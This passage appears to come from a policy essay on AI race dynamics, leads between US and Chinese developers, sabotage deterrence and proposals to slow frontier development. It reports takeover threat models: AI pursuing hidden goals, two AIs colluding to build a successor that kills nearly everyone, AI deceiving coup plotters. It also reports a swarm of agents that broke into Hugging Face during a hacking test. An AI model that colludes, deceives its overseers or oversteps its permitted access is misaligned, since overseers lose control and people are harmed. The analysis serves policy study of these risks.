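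In the story, the theft does little to close the gap, because DeepCent has a tenth of the world's AI compute and OpenBrain has a fifth. DeepCent stays behind more because it has fewer chips than because of OpenBrain's secrecy.

In autumn 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its AI is pursuing goals of its own, and the story then splits into two endings. In one, the company applies quick fixes that only hide the warning signs, and the race continues. American officials let the AI run more and more of the government and the armed forces because its advice is good and they fear China. By the end of 2028, special economic zones produce a million robots a month. Yet OpenBrain's AI never defeats its Chinese counterpart. The two AIs agree to build a successor that serves them both, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In this ending, AI systems gain a decisive advantage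 over people, mainly because both governments hand them authority. A lead of two or three months matters mostly because it gives the Americans a reason not to stop.

In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down to build a model whose reasoning people can read, and its lead shrinks. To protect the lead, the president merges the other leading American projects into OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. DeepCent still catches up by December, but the compute from the merger slowly puts OpenBrain ahead again. A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials takes control of the AI, and some of them daydream about taking over the world. Members can read each other's conversations with the AI, so none of them can plot with it in secret.

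Replacing human workers takes longer than gaining officials' trust. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, and the world has more than three billion workers. If the number of robots started at 12 million and doubled every year, it would match the number of workers in about eight years. In the story, the AI takes over much sooner because people let it run their institutions and because biological weapons don't require a large industry.

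### Factories, organisations and sabotage

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that institutions would change so quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative, that its abilities will keep improving quickly and that it may automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Running a government or a war is mostly open-ended work, and they also see AI's abilities on open-ended tasks lagging further and further behind its abilities on tasks with checkable answers.

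The argument that AI will spread slowly is strongest for economic outgrowth, which requires millions of businesses to reorganise and somebody to build power stations and factories. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because an attacker doesn't need the victim to adopt anything. Slow adoption can even help a group that moves quickly. If most ministries take ten years to introduce AI and one president does it in two, the other institutions may be poorly equipped to resist.

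*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025), written jointly by people from both camps, opposes letting AI control critical systems on its own. This would preserve people's ability to refuse to cooperate, which Davidson and colleagues worry about losing. But such a rule works only if governments follow it even when they believe a rival is about to win.

Rivals might also use force before the leader is ready. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that major powers would sabotage any project that seemed close to giving one state dominance. A state could begin with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and expect the fear of sabotage to keep states from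 trying to dominate.

Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is obvious when it happens, but it would have to attack an AI project before the project succeeds, when outsiders can see little of its progress. There is no agreement on how much progress would justify an attack. The leader could also spread its work over many data centres, and destroying the chips would not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that the threat is supposed to prevent.

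Sabotage that only slows a project can also help the leader. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by 25% at first and later by 40%, which stretches six months of work to ten. If better AI improves both hacking and defences, the follower may be least able to threaten sabotage when it most needs to.

### When a government overrules a company

A company that wanted to dominate would first have to overcome its own government. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled the models for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. The Commerce Department issued the order using its power over exports, Lawfare reported in *The Many Open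 Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order.

The company obeyed immediately, although it had the most capable models of any developer and the government did not. Anthropic depends on American courts, banks, power companies and data centres, and on staff who can go to prison. A company with far better AI might be able to resist for longer, through lobbying and lawsuits or by making itself indispensable to the armed forces, but this case doesn't test that. The order also removed access to the models but left them in Anthropic's possession, so its American staff could in principle have kept using them for research.

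An executive order that same month called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement, but Lawfare describes a licensing system in practice, since the government had also persuaded OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

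Such powers can keep a company in check, but they can also give a few officials early access to capabilities that the public and other branches of government lack. Thirty days is a short time at today's pace, but if capability doubled every month, those officials would be using models twice as capable as any available outside the company and the government.

### Who would hold the power

The heads of a leading company would be in the strongest position if AI did their research, nobody outside the company could inspect it and the government relied on their products. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a milder form of this power that needs no coup. If AI supplied much of the world's mental work, a company could withdraw its systems and disrupt a country as a general strike does. Carvalho expects such companies to become part of the national security state, which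 would make it hard to tell whether executives or officials were in charge.

A government would have the advantage if it acted before companies became indispensable, because it already has soldiers and laws. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) reviews what the administration is doing to keep the United States in the lead. But if AI replaced the officials and soldiers whose consent a president needs, a national lead might give power only to the president and a few advisers. Carvalho adds that elites who no longer needed other people's labour would have less reason to pay for those people's schools or respect their votes.

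Countries without leading AI developers would have little say in whether a technical lead turned into power. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at 5% and warns that Europe may have to choose between depending heavily on foreign AI and becoming economically and strategically marginal.

AI systems themselves would hold the power if people had come to depend on them and the systems pursued goals their makers had not intended. Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive strategic advantage to form a singleton. People in a group might disagree, lose their nerve or refuse to risk everything, whereas copies of one AI could share the same goals.

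People who tried to seize power with AI could end up putting the AI in control. A commenter on LessWrong's *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AI with weapons and strategy while cutting out the colleagues who might notice it deceiving them. They could take over a country and then find that the AI no longer followed their orders.

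## Policies that widen or narrow the gap

Yudkowsky suggested in 2013 that policy might decide whether a takeoff is local or shared. For example, people might deliberately give a project that took great care over safety enough money, computers and good researchers to stay ahead of careless ones, even if open-source sharing would otherwise have kept everyone level. But the careful project would progress more slowly with the same resources. It might require its AI to prove that each change to itself preserved important parts of its design, and Yudkowsky expected the delay to be a significant handicap even if the project had more hardware or better staff than its rivals.

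In the copying model, policy can change how fast the leader's research advances, how fast followers copy it, or how many developers are near the front. US chip controls and defences against distillation slow followers. The most widely discussed proposal of autumn 2026 would slow the leaders too.

### Slowing down by as much as the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a hacking test had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

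Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside every leading company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with government support, to limit the pace of progress, and agreements with China and other authoritarian states would come last. He did not propose to stop training models.

He argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead. He also thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Chinese models are about seven months behind, so by his rule democracies acting alone could gain little more than half a year. He therefore wants to widen the lead while slowing down.

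ChinaTalk considers the limit looser, because Chinese developers owe part of their speed to American progress. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese developers would have no new models to learn from for about six months, and the real gap might stay the same or even grow. Limits on American companies' compute, or on their use of AI in research, would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it.

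The copying model supports this. Suppose the leader's own research increases its capability at a rate of 2 a year (doubling about every four months), the follower's own research does so at a rate of 1, and the copying speed σ is 2. The follower settles at 67% of the leader's level. If the leader slows to 1.5, the follower rises to 80% and stays there. It draws level only if the leader slows to the follower's own rate. A leader whose research is faster can therefore slow down for years and remain ahead. The American advantage in compute suggests that US companies are in this position, at least while chip controls hold.

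Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to admit outside evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". But neither endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. President Trump rejected a slowdown two days after the essay appeared, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

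Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. If all developers slowed down, rivals would find it harder to overtake Anthropic, but a rival a given number of months behind would also trail by less in capability.

Governments would also need a way to check that everyone had slowed down. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares this problem with the test ban treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether its AI is training a successor or answering users' questions.

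### A waiting period for new models

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a law for the leading companies. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its next ones, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block models that passed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei did not specify the thresholds.

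The waiting period would directly limit the leader's acceleration by setting a minimum time between one generation of AI researchers and the next. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself.

| Wait before a new model can help build the next | Most generations in a year | Most generations in a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 8 |
| 60 days | 6 | 2 |
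| 90 days | 4 | 1 |

Training also takes time, so the real numbers would be lower. In the fastest scenarios, the leader goes through a whole series of generations before its rival starts. With a 90-day wait, a company four months ahead could not do this. But American law would not bind a developer in China, so that developer could use each new model immediately.

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*). If capability doubled every three months, a rival that did not wait would be about 1.4 times as capable as Anthropic after a six-week delay.

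Other critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. An effective worldwide ban would limit the leader's gains as well as the followers', but a national ban would leave developers in other countries free to build such AI.

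### How large a lead is enough

Qian doubts that the United States will ever consider its lead large enough to slow down. Several people in Washington told Qian that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would make the country more comfortable with slowing down, but none could say how large the lead had to be. Amodei says the lead should be "as large as possible", which doesn't specify when slowing down would become acceptable.

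According to Qian, whenever China is behind on one measure, people turn to another on which it seems to be ahead. Some cite prominent researchers who have moved back to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Others cite China's data, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, and developers in both countries train largely on the same pages.

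Companies have an interest in sustaining the worry that regulation would let China get ahead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traced the argument to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued that America's tenfold advantage in compute gave it a lead of one to two years, and that safety rules would shorten this lead too little to matter. The rules it discussed were much milder than a deliberate slowdown.

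Qian's criticism does not prove that the present seven-month lead is enough. Nobody knows how long the necessary safety work will take, and an undetected acceleration in China could quickly erase the lead. But without a target for the size of the lead, people can use "get ahead first" to justify putting off a slowdown indefinitely.

### Revealing a lead without giving it away

A government needs to know how fast a company is progressing to decide whether to slow it down. But many of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected developers to keep their most capable systems in-house.

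*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI companies to give standard reports to governments and outside auditors. Some of its co-authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The reports could cover the share of research done by AI, how quickly algorithms become more efficient, and how a company divides its spending among people, experiments and automated researchers. The spending figures would improve estimates of r, the returns to research. Existing laws either don't adequately cover AI that companies use only for their own research or don't specify what to report.

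Chan and colleagues also suggest placing auditors inside some companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, and federal examiners supervise national banks on site.

Auditors can show that a company is ahead without revealing how it got there, because many different methods could produce the same rate of progress. A rival that read METR's estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace would not know which changes to copy. An auditor bound by confidentiality can check such a figure against the company's records and publish only the result.

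Some information would still leak. Auditors learn which methods work and may later take jobs elsewhere. Just knowing that something works can help a rival, as OpenAI's announcement of o1 helped DeepSeek. A breakdown of spending would reveal more than a single figure for the rate of progress, so it might go to a regulator but not the public.

Knowing who is ahead can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team can improve its chances of winning by taking fewer precautions. In the model, the risk of disaster rises as the teams learn more about one another's abilities. A team that knows it is narrowly behind has a strong reason to skip precautions, while one that knows it is far ahead has less reason to do so. Telling a regulator about a narrow lead may therefore be safer than telling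 the runner-up.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* describes METR, a small evaluation organisation, as having a "monopoly on trust", but METR could hardly watch every leading company at once.

### Open weights and shared models

Releasing a model's weights also narrows the gap, because everyone with enough chips gets the same model on the same day and the developer can't later withdraw it. If one company or government tried to use AI against the public, others would have AI to detect and resist the attempt.

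Releasing models openly offers limited protection, because a company that released its best model would still have more chips than almost anyone who downloaded it. Others could check its code or legal arguments but not match its research. Today's best open models are also several months behind the best closed ones.

Open release also gives dangerous abilities to people who want to misuse them, and lets those people remove a model's safeguards. How much harm this does depends on whether defenders can use the same model as quickly as attackers. Chan and colleagues think this is possible in cybersecurity, where AI can speed up both sides. In biology, a virus spreads by itself, whereas somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. A model that finds software flaws may therefore be safer to release than one that helps to design pathogens, although one general model may do both.

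In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks. The models it considered were far less capable than today's.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that openness makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI, but also brings competitors closer together, which leaves the leader less time to pause for safety. He favoured letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans, which would not require the project to publish its methods.

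A developer could instead share its best models with a limited set of institutions, such as courts, legislatures, universities and rival safety teams. Chan and colleagues want citizens and civil society groups to have timely access to AI that can help them detect and contest unlawful uses of AI. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can watch for misuse, but it can also cut off an institution that is investigating it. If each institution holds its own copy of the weights, the developer can't cut off access, but thieves have more places to steal from. If ten institutions each have an independent 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 18%.

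### One project or several

Some people want the United States to merge its leading AI projects instead of restraining each one. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people across most fields. The commission wanted the United States to get there first, but a merged project could also use its lead to slow down, since it would have no American rival a few months behind.

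Merging would also pool chips and secret methods. At the growth rates behind the earlier estimate of China's compute disadvantage, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. Three equal developers that combined their training compute would gain

ln 3 / ln 13.5 ≈ 0.42 years

or about five months. This is a one-time gain, and it would disappear if the merger itself disrupted research for five months.

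The main objection to merging Western AGI projects is that it would remove the rivals who could check the leader. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. The effect on the race is less clear. Companies would stop racing each other, but China might see the merger as a bid for dominance and speed up. A single project might be easier to guard, but it would also attract more spies, and a thief would get everyone's methods at once.

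Keeping several projects under the same mandatory limits would preserve some of those checks. But companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law, so Amodei's plan depends on the government. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let officials slow down every company except a favourite, which would produce one leader without a merger.

### China's draft export controls

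Countries that are behind in AI can also restrict exports. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website, app or programming interface. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

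The controls would probably do little to hold back the American leaders, who have less to copy from developers behind them than the other way around. They could hurt developers in other countries who build on Chinese open-weight models more, especially if licensing delayed new releases. If China took the lead in some area, the same rules would let it keep more of its advances at home.

### Time for safety and concentrated power

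A wide lead gives a careful developer time to test its systems, but it also lets a reckless or ambitious one act before anyone can stop it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January Amodei himself listed AI companies as a source of risk, just after authoritarian governments, because they control large data centres and can influence many millions of users. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Altman also named loss of control over AI and the concentration of power in one person or company as major risks.

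The two aims conflict less if several companies share the lead. Suppose three American developers were equally capable and all a year ahead of everyone else. They could spend part of that year on safety without letting a foreign rival overtake them, and each could check the others' models. But they would have to agree to slow down together, because otherwise competition among them would use up the year. Officials who enforced the agreement would gain power over all three companies, so courts and legislatures would need access to the auditors' findings and to comparable AI.

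A larger lead could also make an agreement with China harder to reach. The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which one side pauses and the other sprints to overtake it. The larger the winner's advantage, the less room there is for an agreement that both sides would keep. In the model, the trailing side stops sprinting if it grows more afraid of a catastrophe, but having fewer chips does not stop it. By that reasoning, sharing evidence of dangerous AI behaviour with Beijing might do more to pace AI development than another chip restriction, although the restriction would still protect the lead if talks failed.

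Anthropic's strategy resembles Yudkowsky's careful project, since Amodei argues that a company has more influence over the industry's safety practices when it leads. He admits that leading also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can set an example from second place, and Amodei accepts this. A careful company might then lose little influence over safety by letting a rival go first, but it would have no control over what the rival did with the lead.
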